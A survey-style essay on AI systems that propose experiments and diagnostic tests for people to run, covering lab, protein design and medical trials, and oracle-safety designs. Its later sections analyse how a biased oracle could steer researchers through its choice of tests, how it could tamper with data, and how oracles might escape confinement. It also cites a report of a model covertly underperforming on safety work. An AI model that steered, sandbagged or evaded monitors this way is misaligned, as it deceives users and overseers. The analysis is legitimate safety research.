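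The successes were also uneven across targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. A second experiment had higher success rates because it altered existing antibodies and nanobodies. In that experiment, 128 of 182 nanobody designs with new binding loops attached to their target, and 179 of 272 altered antibody fragments could still bind. The two experiments set different tasks, so the second was not a round of feedback on the first.

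Anthropic ran a similar test with Claude a few months earlier. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude chose and ran existing design programs, and two outside companies made and tested the designs. Claude found working proteins for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Across all the runs, 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) attached to their targets. The testing company Adaptyv found that Claude's success rates were higher than those of human designers in Adaptyv's earlier competitions.

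Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, suggests several explanations for this lead besides better judgment. Claude had 16,000 words of expert instructions, and the design programs may have improved since the competitions. The targets were also well known, so Claude could have looked up what had worked before. Wilke also points out that Claude produced its designs in one attempt and never used laboratory results to improve its method.

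### Good proposals with little feedback

Only one of these projects sent laboratory results back to the system before it made its next proposals.

| Project | Tested | Worked | Comparison | Feedback rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukemia drugs | 5 | 3 | Non-leukemia cells | 0 |
| Co-Scientist, drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | Non-leukemia cells | 0 |
| Co-Scientist, liver targets | 3 | 2 | Scarring and toxicity in model livers | 0 |
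| Robin | 5, then 10 | Y-27632, then ripasudil | Untreated cells | 1 |
| Virtual Lab | 92 | 2 highlighted | Original nanobodies | 0 |
| GPT-6.2, new proteins | 322 | 35 | Earlier result for RFdiffusion | 0 |
| Claude, new proteins | 1,320 | 354 | Earlier human entries | 0 |

These successes therefore show the value of good proposals, but they provide little evidence about the value of adapting them to earlier results. Most came from a single list of proposals, as did the largest gain in GPT-5's cloning project. An oracle could have provided the same list, and its users would have waited for results only once.

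More feedback might still have been useful. Researchers may have stopped after one round because laboratory tests are slow and expensive. If so, the lack of feedback is partly a result of having people do the work. An agent with its own equipment might have kept going and found something better, as Sonnet 4.6 did over ten rounds of gene searches.

### What the success rates leave out

Co-Scientist's success rate is hard to interpret because experts chose which drugs to test. If 18 of the 30 leukemia drugs would have worked, picking five at random would give three successes on average, so the experts' choices added nothing. If only six would have worked, random picks would average one success, so the experts' choices tripled the number. Testing five random drugs from the other 25 would have helped distinguish these cases. Robin's result is easier to interpret in this respect because the scientists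 took its top five in order. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that Co-Scientist's results support only the claim that it generated candidates that succeeded in laboratory tests under expert guidance.

Nobody knows how many failures went unreported. Scientists had entered 203 research goals into Co-Scientist by February 2025, and the paper describes laboratory evidence in three areas. Ghareeb and colleagues also had Robin generate hypotheses for ten other diseases. Most of these proposals have probably never been tested, so they aren't unreported failures, but people tend to pursue and publish the promising ones. Wilke similarly argues that nobody would be discussing Claude's designs if they had failed.

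Many of the ideas were also partly in the literature. Robin had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps some of these eye cells take up debris, and the Virtual Lab started with nanobodies that people had discovered. Some people called ripasudil "obvious in retrospect". Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replies in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that what matters is whether it helps patients.

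Connecting known facts can still be valuable. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that may also prevent hearing loss. Scientists understood how it worked by 2010 but took another ten years to discover its effect on hearing. Finding such a connection sooner takes wide reading and good judgment, which don't require control of a laboratory.

Most of these studies lack an expert baseline. Gottweis and colleagues collected experts' best guesses on 15 research goals, but compared them with Co-Scientist's proposals using the system's own tournament ratings, not experiments. A fair comparison would give experts and the AI system the same literature, deadline and number of tests, and the people running the tests wouldn't know who had proposed what. The Claude study comes closest to this, but its human competitors had worked earlier, possibly with older tools.

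### When testing becomes the bottleneck

By Amdahl's law, speeding up only the proposals soon saves little more time, because the tests still take as long as before. If scientists take six months to arrive at a hypothesis and six more to test it, a system that produces the hypothesis in two days, as Co-Scientist did, cuts the project roughly in half. Producing it in two minutes would save only about two more days.

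AI systems can propose far more candidates than scientists can test. Bisht and colleagues cite GNoME, an AI system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, 736 of which other researchers had independently made by the time its paper came out. Testing capacity is also limited in protein design. Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition*, held with Anthropic in autumn 2026, offered over $1 million worth of tests for more than 5,000 designs, or roughly $200 each. Selected teams had reserved places for only about 15 designs per challenge, although software can generate far more.

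Better ranking can make up for some of this shortage. If 5% of a system's proposals would work, testing 50 at random yields 2.5 successes on average. If ranking raises the success rate among those tested to 20%, 50 tests yield ten, as many as 200 random tests would. Asking more models for ideas helps less. Bisht and colleagues had 12 leading models suggest hypotheses based on published papers. On one set of papers, ten suggestions from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by their measure, and ten from different models to only 3.6.

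Making hypotheses easier to generate also produces more false discoveries. If ten of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a test that detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones would confirm eight true hypotheses and about 50 false ones. Repeating the test on those 58 would leave about six true and two or three false, which means much of the value comes from the second test. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems publicly register every hypothesis before testing it, which would also reveal the ones that fail.

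Where people's manual work limits the number of tests, laboratories have a strong reason to replace it with machines. As at Ginkgo, they can do so without giving the AI control of the equipment. A person could have sent Onava all 322 proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs in a single message.

People also have to ration the tests. Experts can remove weak proposals, but they may also remove good ones that look strange to them, and the system then never learns from those experiments. A laboratory could reserve some tests for the system's top choices, whatever the experts think of them, as long as they are safe. This would depend on people reviewing proposals carefully enough to catch unsafe ones, which they may not do.

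Scarce tests also make feedback more valuable. Suppose there are ten families of ten drugs each, and the only drugs that work are five in one family. With 20 tests in one round, a laboratory can try two drugs from each family and find one that works, on average. With two rounds of ten, it can try one drug from each family, then test the rest of any family where that drug worked. If none worked, it tries another from each. The same number of tests then finds about 2.8 working drugs on average, and an oracle's users would have to relay only one extra set of results.

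## Medicine: systems that recommend the next diagnostic test

Laboratories ration tests mainly because they are slow and expensive. Doctors also ration them because a test can hurt the patient. Since the 1960s, researchers have written programs that weigh what each diagnostic test would reveal against its drawbacks, then recommend the best one. People carry out the tests and report the results, so these programs are oracles.

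### Early diagnostic programs

Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, described a program at MIT that worked through a diagnosis one test at a time. A doctor first gave it the probability of each disease, how often each disease causes each sign, and the costs of every test and every possible misdiagnosis. The doctor then typed in a complaint, such as a persistent cough, and the program began a cycle:

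1. It updated the probability of each disease, raising those that predicted the new finding well and lowering the others.
2. For each test, it calculated the average loss from misdiagnosis that would remain once the result was known, and added the cost of the test.
3. It compared these totals with the expected loss from making a diagnosis immediately.
4. If a test came out best, the program named it, waited for the doctor to report the result, and started again.

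The doctor could overrule the program, which then offered its second choice, or ask it for the best test of a particular hypothesis. Users could also limit how many steps ahead the program looked, because looking far ahead took too much computation. With ten tests available, for example, there are 30,240 ways to choose five and run them in order.

Gorry tried the program on 12 real cases of bone tumors. It reached the same diagnoses with about 17 findings per case as with all 30 or so, and ten of the 12 diagnoses matched the pathologist's. Most of the findings came from a single X-ray, so choosing among them saved little, but the same reduction would matter if each finding needed its own test. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented the method to doctors in a leading medical journal.

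MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised on antibiotics, shows how much trouble it could cause to have a person relay the information. MYCIN selected the questions, and the doctor typed short answers. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by its developers, the program therefore didn't have to interpret ordinary English, but doctors couldn't volunteer a crucial fact until MYCIN asked for it. They would also have had to find a free terminal, log on and retype laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy. The developers thought MYCIN's advice was excellent but expected doctors to reject the program for these reasons, and no hospital ever used it routinely.

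Its successor, ONCOCIN, helped manage cancer treatment and fitted into doctors' existing work. They entered each patient's data in any order on a screen that replaced a paper form, and needed only five to seven minutes at the terminal. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in 1981.

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a system that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. The pathologist looked at a tissue sample and entered its most striking features, and Pathfinder calculated the probability of each disease. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* explains that the system then computed the value of perfect information for every feature not yet reported. This is how much better the expected outcome would be if the pathologist knew about that feature for certain before deciding. Pathfinder displayed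 the features with the highest values, and the pathologist looked for those next.

### A choice between two tests

The value of a test depends on whether its result could change the treatment. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease that a drug cures. Leaving the disease untreated does 100 points of harm, and giving the drug to a healthy person does 25. The points can represent money, pain or danger, provided that everything is on the same scale. If p is the probability of disease, treatment does less expected harm when

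25 × (1 − p) < 100 × p,

which is true whenever p is above 20%. That figure is the treatment threshold. At 10%, the doctor should leave the patient untreated, with an expected harm of 10 points.

Two tests are available. A blood test costs 1 point, detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. A biopsy costs 6 points, including the pain and risk, detects 98% of cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. A positive blood test raises the probability of disease to 47%, so the doctor treats the patient, and a negative one lowers it to 2%, so the doctor doesn't. The table shows the cost of testing plus the expected harm from wrong decisions.

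| Plan | Testing | Wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Blood test | 1 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| Biopsy | 6 | 0.43 | 6.43 |
| Blood test, then biopsy if positive | 2.02 | 2.18 | 4.20 |

The biopsy is more informative, but the blood test is better to recommend first. If the two tests make independent errors, the best plan is adaptive and saves the biopsy for the 17% of patients with a positive blood test. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, describes this general strategy as gathering information with less risky or costly tests before making a critical decision.

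Suppose another patient starts with a 60% chance of disease. Without a test, the doctor treats, and the expected harm is again 10 points. The blood test would reduce uncertainty by 0.38 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for the first patient. But a positive result would mean a 92% chance of disease and a negative one a 25% chance. Both are above the treatment threshold, so the doctor would treat either way, and the test would add 1 point of harm with no benefit. The biopsy is worth doing for this patient because a negative result would lower the probability to 3%. A system that ranked tests only by expected information gain would not account for whether a result could change the treatment.

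### Microsoft's diagnostic benchmark

Language models can now choose tests without a doctor first entering tables of probabilities. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), using 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. A model or doctor could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

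A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and released findings only in response to specific requests, without interpreting them. If someone ordered a test that the original doctors had never run, the gatekeeper invented a result consistent with the rest of the case. An earlier version had replied "Not Available", which revealed that the original doctors hadn't run the test. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

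Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for mistakes. All the versions of MAI-DxO in the table used OpenAI's o3. Costs are estimates based on American prices, including $300 for each doctor's visit.

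| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons found in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. After the patient confirmed drinking it, MAI-DxO ordered a few targeted tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

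The comparison with physicians is much less fair than the comparison between AI systems. The physicians were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could take as long as they liked and order any number of tests, but the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources, partly because the published answers were online. At work, they could have consulted colleagues and textbooks or referred the patient to a specialist. They also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. The results show that MAI-DxO chose tests well, but not that it is four times as accurate as doctors at work.

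### Simulated patients and real wards

The gatekeeper answers every specific request immediately and accurately, and the patient's condition does not change during the questioning. An agent that could order its own tests would have received the same text as MAI-DxO, so by the equivalence argument it would have done no better. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system chooses tests and uses the results, without any of the losses that a person relaying its requests might introduce.

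Gorry's program used a similar arrangement in 1967. A set of routines called the generator could pick a disease at random, present some of its signs, and answer the program's requests for test results. His model also assumed that every test was accurate and that no test changed the patient's condition.

On a ward, a patient may refuse a biopsy, a scanner may be unavailable for days, or a nurse may spoil a sample. The patient's condition can change before the results arrive. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark omits waiting times, discomfort, risk to patients and the availability of tests. It also contains no healthy patients, so it can't be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would order a dangerous test for someone with a harmless complaint.

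Physical examination is another difference. A case file records signs that the original doctors noticed, so a system that asks about the heart benefits from their skill. On a ward, the answer depends on the skill of whoever examines the patient. An inexperienced clinician may miss a faint murmur and report a normal heartbeat, and the system can't fully make up for that by choosing better questions.

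### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a recommendation system on real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during each visit. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinician finishes a section of the record, AI Consult shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow one for optional advice, or a red alert. The clinician has to open and acknowledge a red alert, but can leave the decision unchanged. Because AI Consult reads notes that clinicians would write anyway, it largely avoids the extra typing that MYCIN required.

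Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Independent physicians, who didn't know which visits had involved AI Consult, rated the notes from a random sample. These are the results for the main study period of seven weeks:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
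| Medical history and examination | 32% | 22–41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

The choice of tests improved least, and the true improvement could be close to zero. The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down, so part of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked there or at Penda.

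Good advice alone didn't change what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without access, AI Consult ran silently, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, which means that clinicians who could see the alerts hardly acted on them. Penda then made several changes:

- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, because slow advice arrived after the clinician had moved on.
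- The quality team adjusted the threshold for red alerts, so that they no longer asked for tests the clinics didn't offer or details that clinicians there didn't usually collect.
- Managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. Some had been writing them after the patient had already gone to collect medicine.
- Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, and each clinician learned how their own rate of unresolved alerts compared with other people's.

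The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterward. Penda made these changes close together while clinicians were also gaining practice, so the study can't show which change mattered most. But all the changes concerned the relay, and the underlying model stayed the same. Timing had also mattered during development. Penda first intended to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

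### How often clinicians ignored the alerts

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), focused on whether patients recovered. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. This time, Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, though it couldn't rule out a modest one. However, experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group.

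The trial showed little sign that the tool led to more testing. Among patients whom clinicians classed as at risk of diabetes, 5.1% of the AI group and 5.8% of the control group got a diabetes test.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Because only 82 pieces were rated neutral or worse, clinicians must have ignored at least 150 that the experts considered safe and appropriate.

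The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians completely ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came after they had followed it fully or in part. For example, a clinician might order a recommended test but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. Counting only the cases where clinicians ignored the advice would miss most of the unjustified decisions. These figures describe one tool in one network of clinics, so the rate could be very different for other alerts.

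### What the clinician adds

If a clinician had accepted all 1,000 pieces of advice, patients would have received the 42 bad ones, while rejecting everything would have lost the 918 good ones. Accepting everything does less harm than rejecting everything unless a bad piece of advice is, on average, more than about 22 times as harmful as missing a good one. That is possible if the bad advice includes a dangerous procedure and the good advice is mostly about routine tests. A clinician who can tell good advice from bad does better than one who follows either rule, but the many ignored alerts suggest that Penda's clinicians often couldn't, or didn't have time to.

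Clinicians also gather information that no program can get from the record. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, but a program that reads typed notes couldn't have heard the sound.

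Knowledge of the patient can change which test is best. In the earlier example, the best plan for the first patient was a biopsy after a positive blood test. Suppose the clinician knows that this patient takes an herbal remedy that makes bleeding more likely, and that this raises the harm assigned to the biopsy from 6 points to 15. After a positive blood test, the expected harm is then 16 points for the biopsy plan and 13 for immediate treatment. The clinician is right to overrule the program, although it calculated correctly from the harm values it had. If the remedy had been in the record, the program could have made the same adjustment.

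Patients can also weigh the harms of testing and treatment differently. Someone who dreads a biopsy may reasonably prefer a small risk of unnecessary treatment. Doctors need the patient's consent in any case, and an agent that ordered its own tests would need it too.

Approving a query in medicine can therefore protect the patient from the test itself, a purpose approval lacks for most web searches. Gorry counted discomfort and danger to the patient among a test's drawbacks, and a person who stops a needless biopsy prevents that harm even if the program would have interpreted the result perfectly. But refusing a safe and useful test can also harm the patient. In the example, skipping the blood test nearly doubles the first patient's expected harm, from 5.25 points to 10.

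The program learns less when a clinician refuses a test without giving a reason. Penda's count of unresolved alerts didn't show whether clinicians had missed an alert or had read it and disagreed. When a clinician refused a test, Gorry's program offered its next-best one. If the clinician typed "bleeding risk" as the reason, a modern system could reassess the risk of every remaining test before choosing again.

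## How recommended experiments can steer the people who run them

Gorry's program ranked diagnostic tests by the harms that a doctor had entered, so its advice served the doctor's aims. An oracle that ranks experiments by some other standard can lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, even when they run every experiment correctly and every result is true. This is because the choice of experiments determines which facts people learn and which mistakes remain possible.

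### A prosecutor who never lies

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything the investigation finds.

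Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. After a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always comes out positive for guilty defendants and also comes out positive for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

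A positive result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, which is just enough to convict. So the judge convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She gains nothing from the investigation, because her verdict is right for 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because a rational judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her belief before it. If she convicts a share q of defendants, each at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5q can't exceed her starting belief of 0.3. In general, with a starting probability p and a threshold t, the share is at most p/t. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most 33%, so a stricter standard of proof gives the prosecutor much less room to steer her.

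The prosecutor doesn't need to know the judge's starting belief either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. With a conviction threshold of 50%, that rate is consistent with anywhere from 20% to 70% of defendants being guilty. An investigation designed for 20% would come out positive for every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in four. If 30% are actually guilty, it still leads to convictions in 47.5% of cases.

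### The same choice in a laboratory

Suppose a company will develop a drug if it is at least 50% likely to work, and starts out thinking the chance is 30%. It asks an oracle which laboratory test to run. If the oracle's training has left it favoring development, it can recommend a test that all working drugs and three in seven useless drugs pass. Technicians run the test carefully and report the results in full. Out of 100 such drugs, the company develops 60, and 30 of those are useless.

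This test provides 0.28 bits of information on average, while a perfect one would provide 0.88. The company may not notice the difference, because it may know only about the tests that the oracle lists. The judge also knew exactly how often the investigation would incriminate an innocent person, but the company may not know how often useless drugs pass. If it believes that they rarely do, the limit of 60% no longer applies, and the oracle could recommend a test that nearly every drug passes.

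Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain whenever the other person would not already do what the persuader wants and a small change in belief would not alter the decision. Many research decisions meet these conditions, since a laboratory usually funds a trial only after the evidence passes some threshold. But the example requires a persuader with a preference about the decision. An oracle without one might still recommend a poor test, but its mistakes would not consistently favor development.

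People may not notice when an AI system's work is skewed. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### Why a request reaches further than an answer

Researchers studied the dangers of oracles well before AI systems could design useful experiments. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. According to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*, they discussed both physical confinement and the psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit in its users. Confinement can't protect users from this exploitation, because they have to read the oracle's answers for it to be useful. *Fundamental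 Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites their work for the view that isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims conflict with those of its users.

An ordinary answer changes what people believe and may lead them to act, but an experiment is recommended so that people will run it. To do so, they buy materials and reserve machines, and in medicine they may put a patient at risk. At Ginkgo, for example, staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested and ran hundreds of plates that it had designed. An oracle with harmful aims would have had the same access to people and equipment.

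The system then receives the results, so it can learn what its requests accomplish. If it proposes 20 experiments and receives 14 results, it also learns which kinds of requests people refuse. An oracle that answers one question and then shuts down gets no such feedback.

Armstrong's forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes how a plan could extend this influence. He argues that the best plan for almost any goal would use the tool itself. Without explicitly asking for more power, the plan might get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would indirectly make the tool an agent. In the comments, one reader objects that a tool told to do one thing and stop will stop, just as Google Maps doesn't send people somewhere they didn't ask to go. Armstrong replies that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still turn it into an agent. Another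 commenter considers such scenarios too vague to be useful without a definite design, and Armstrong accepts that it is unclear how far his simple example applies to real systems.

In research, frequent consultation is hard to interpret as a warning sign, because an honest oracle using an adaptive method would also ask people to come back often.

### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs that should be safe even if an oracle is extremely intelligent and would escape given the chance. They assume perfect physical confinement, so the oracle could escape only through its answers.

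The first design, the counterfactual oracle, never earns a reward for an answer that people read. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer. At all other times the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people see what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule that makes an honest forecast the best answer, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, so its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

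Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, publishing the prediction raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could do better by predicting 10.5, which would be exactly right only because publishing it would raise the company's profit from 6 to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

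The counterfactual design suits forecasts better than recommendations. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. A recommended experiment is even harder to score, since it has no effect unless someone reads it. People could instead ask the oracle to forecast the result of each possible experiment, then choose which ones to run. But if erasures happened 1% of the time, collecting 1,000 scored forecasts would take about 100,000 questions, and people would have to run the 1,000 experiments whose forecasts were erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning.

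The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In research, this could be a list of approved experiments. Choosing one of 16 conveys at most four bits, which is too little for a persuasive argument or computer code. But ten such choices in a row convey up to 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion sequences. Answers that are safe separately might be dangerous together, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, and they want people to check each answer before asking for another.

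This rule discourages some useful experiments. For example, an oracle rewarded one answer at a time would have no reason to recommend calibrating an instrument, because calibration only helps later measurements. Judging success can also be expensive. To test whether an oracle is good at picking research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding its choice alongside a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. Limiting the oracle to a short list doesn't prevent the prosecutor's kind of steering either, because if the list contains a fair test and a biased one, a single bit is enough to pick the biased one.

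### When accuracy rewards a more predictable world

A prediction that influences its own outcome is called performative. The term comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on its predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out two standards for a good model:

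- A stable model θₛ has the lowest error on D(θₛ), the data that its own use produces.
- An optimal model θₒ has the lowest error when each candidate θ is judged on its own data, D(θ).

The optimal model's error is never higher than the stable model's. Developers who search for the optimal model reward any influence on the world that makes predictions easier, whereas those who search for a stable model treat the data as given at each step.

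Suppose an oracle recommends one of two procedures for growing cells and also predicts the yield. Procedure A yields 10 or 30 milligrams with equal probability, so even the best prediction, 20, is always off by 10. Procedure B always yields 12. If developers train the oracle to minimize its errors on whatever experiments people run next, it will learn to recommend B, even though A yields two thirds more on average and nobody gave the oracle a preference for low yields. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since making the world more predictable would be a good way to do that.

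Aiming for stability avoids this incentive but doesn't guarantee good predictions. The usual method is to retrain a model repeatedly on the data its last version helped produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which such methods settle on the model with the highest error instead of the lowest. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, warns that some methods may also favor models with less variable data and so increase bias.

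An objective that rewards information instead of accuracy would not favor procedure B, because people learn nothing from an experiment whose outcome is already certain. But it could reward tampering with the source of the information. Suppose a system's score depends on how confident it becomes after each result. It might recommend discarding samples that have partly dried out, when those happen to be the samples that contradict its leading theory. Its confidence and score would rise, while the people running the experiment would know less than before. Using the formula for expected information gain would not prevent this if the system's model of the experiment leaves out the bias introduced by discarding those samples.

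Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments that Scientist AI may propose. They would also have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about, so that it doesn't plan to alter its own code. Changes to the code are easier to rule out than a biased rule for discarding samples, which can look like ordinary laboratory practice.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

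LawZero, the research organization developing Scientist AI, tries to prevent an oracle from acquiring a reason to steer people. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a soccer player who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. If he plays for Brazil, he can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. An AI trained to be right about events it can influence has the same incentive to make its predictions come true.

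*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called consequence-invariant training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and reward it only for matching the probabilities that those data support. No part of the training may favor a version of the predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own advice, as it would forecast anything else. If people run a recommended experiment, the result can be added to the data for a later training run, but it can't be used to reward or penalize the version that recommended it.

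They also give a formal test of the idea, which compares futures that the starting assumptions treat as equivalent. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction changes the odds of each step. A predictor that passes the test can't always push the marker toward a particular point on the right, because it would have to push equally toward the matching point on the left. It could still push the marker toward the center, which is its own mirror image, so the test doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

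Consequence-invariant training would rule out some common ways of improving a research system. A laboratory could not keep whichever version had recommended the most successful experiments, and developers could not use the kind of reinforcement learning used to train many web research agents. Scientist AI would instead learn from synthetic examples how to choose experiments, and it might miss strategies that a system can learn only from practice.

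In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose a separate method for self-fulfilling predictions, which is to ask the predictor how likely an event would be under each answer it might give. They say that evaluating these hypothetical cases accurately is an open problem. For the fictional company, this method would show that publishing a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, while publishing a forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. If several forecasts would each prove correct, software outside the predictor chooses among them using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one least likely to cause harm.

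Another safeguard, the guardrail, withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much. This assumes that silence is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. Medicine has many such cases, since skipping a useful test can harm the patient.

### The 2026 safety bound

Even with honest training, developers might end up with a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this probability:

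probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm beyond a set limit. If randomly initialized predictors are sorted into groups with similar overall error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

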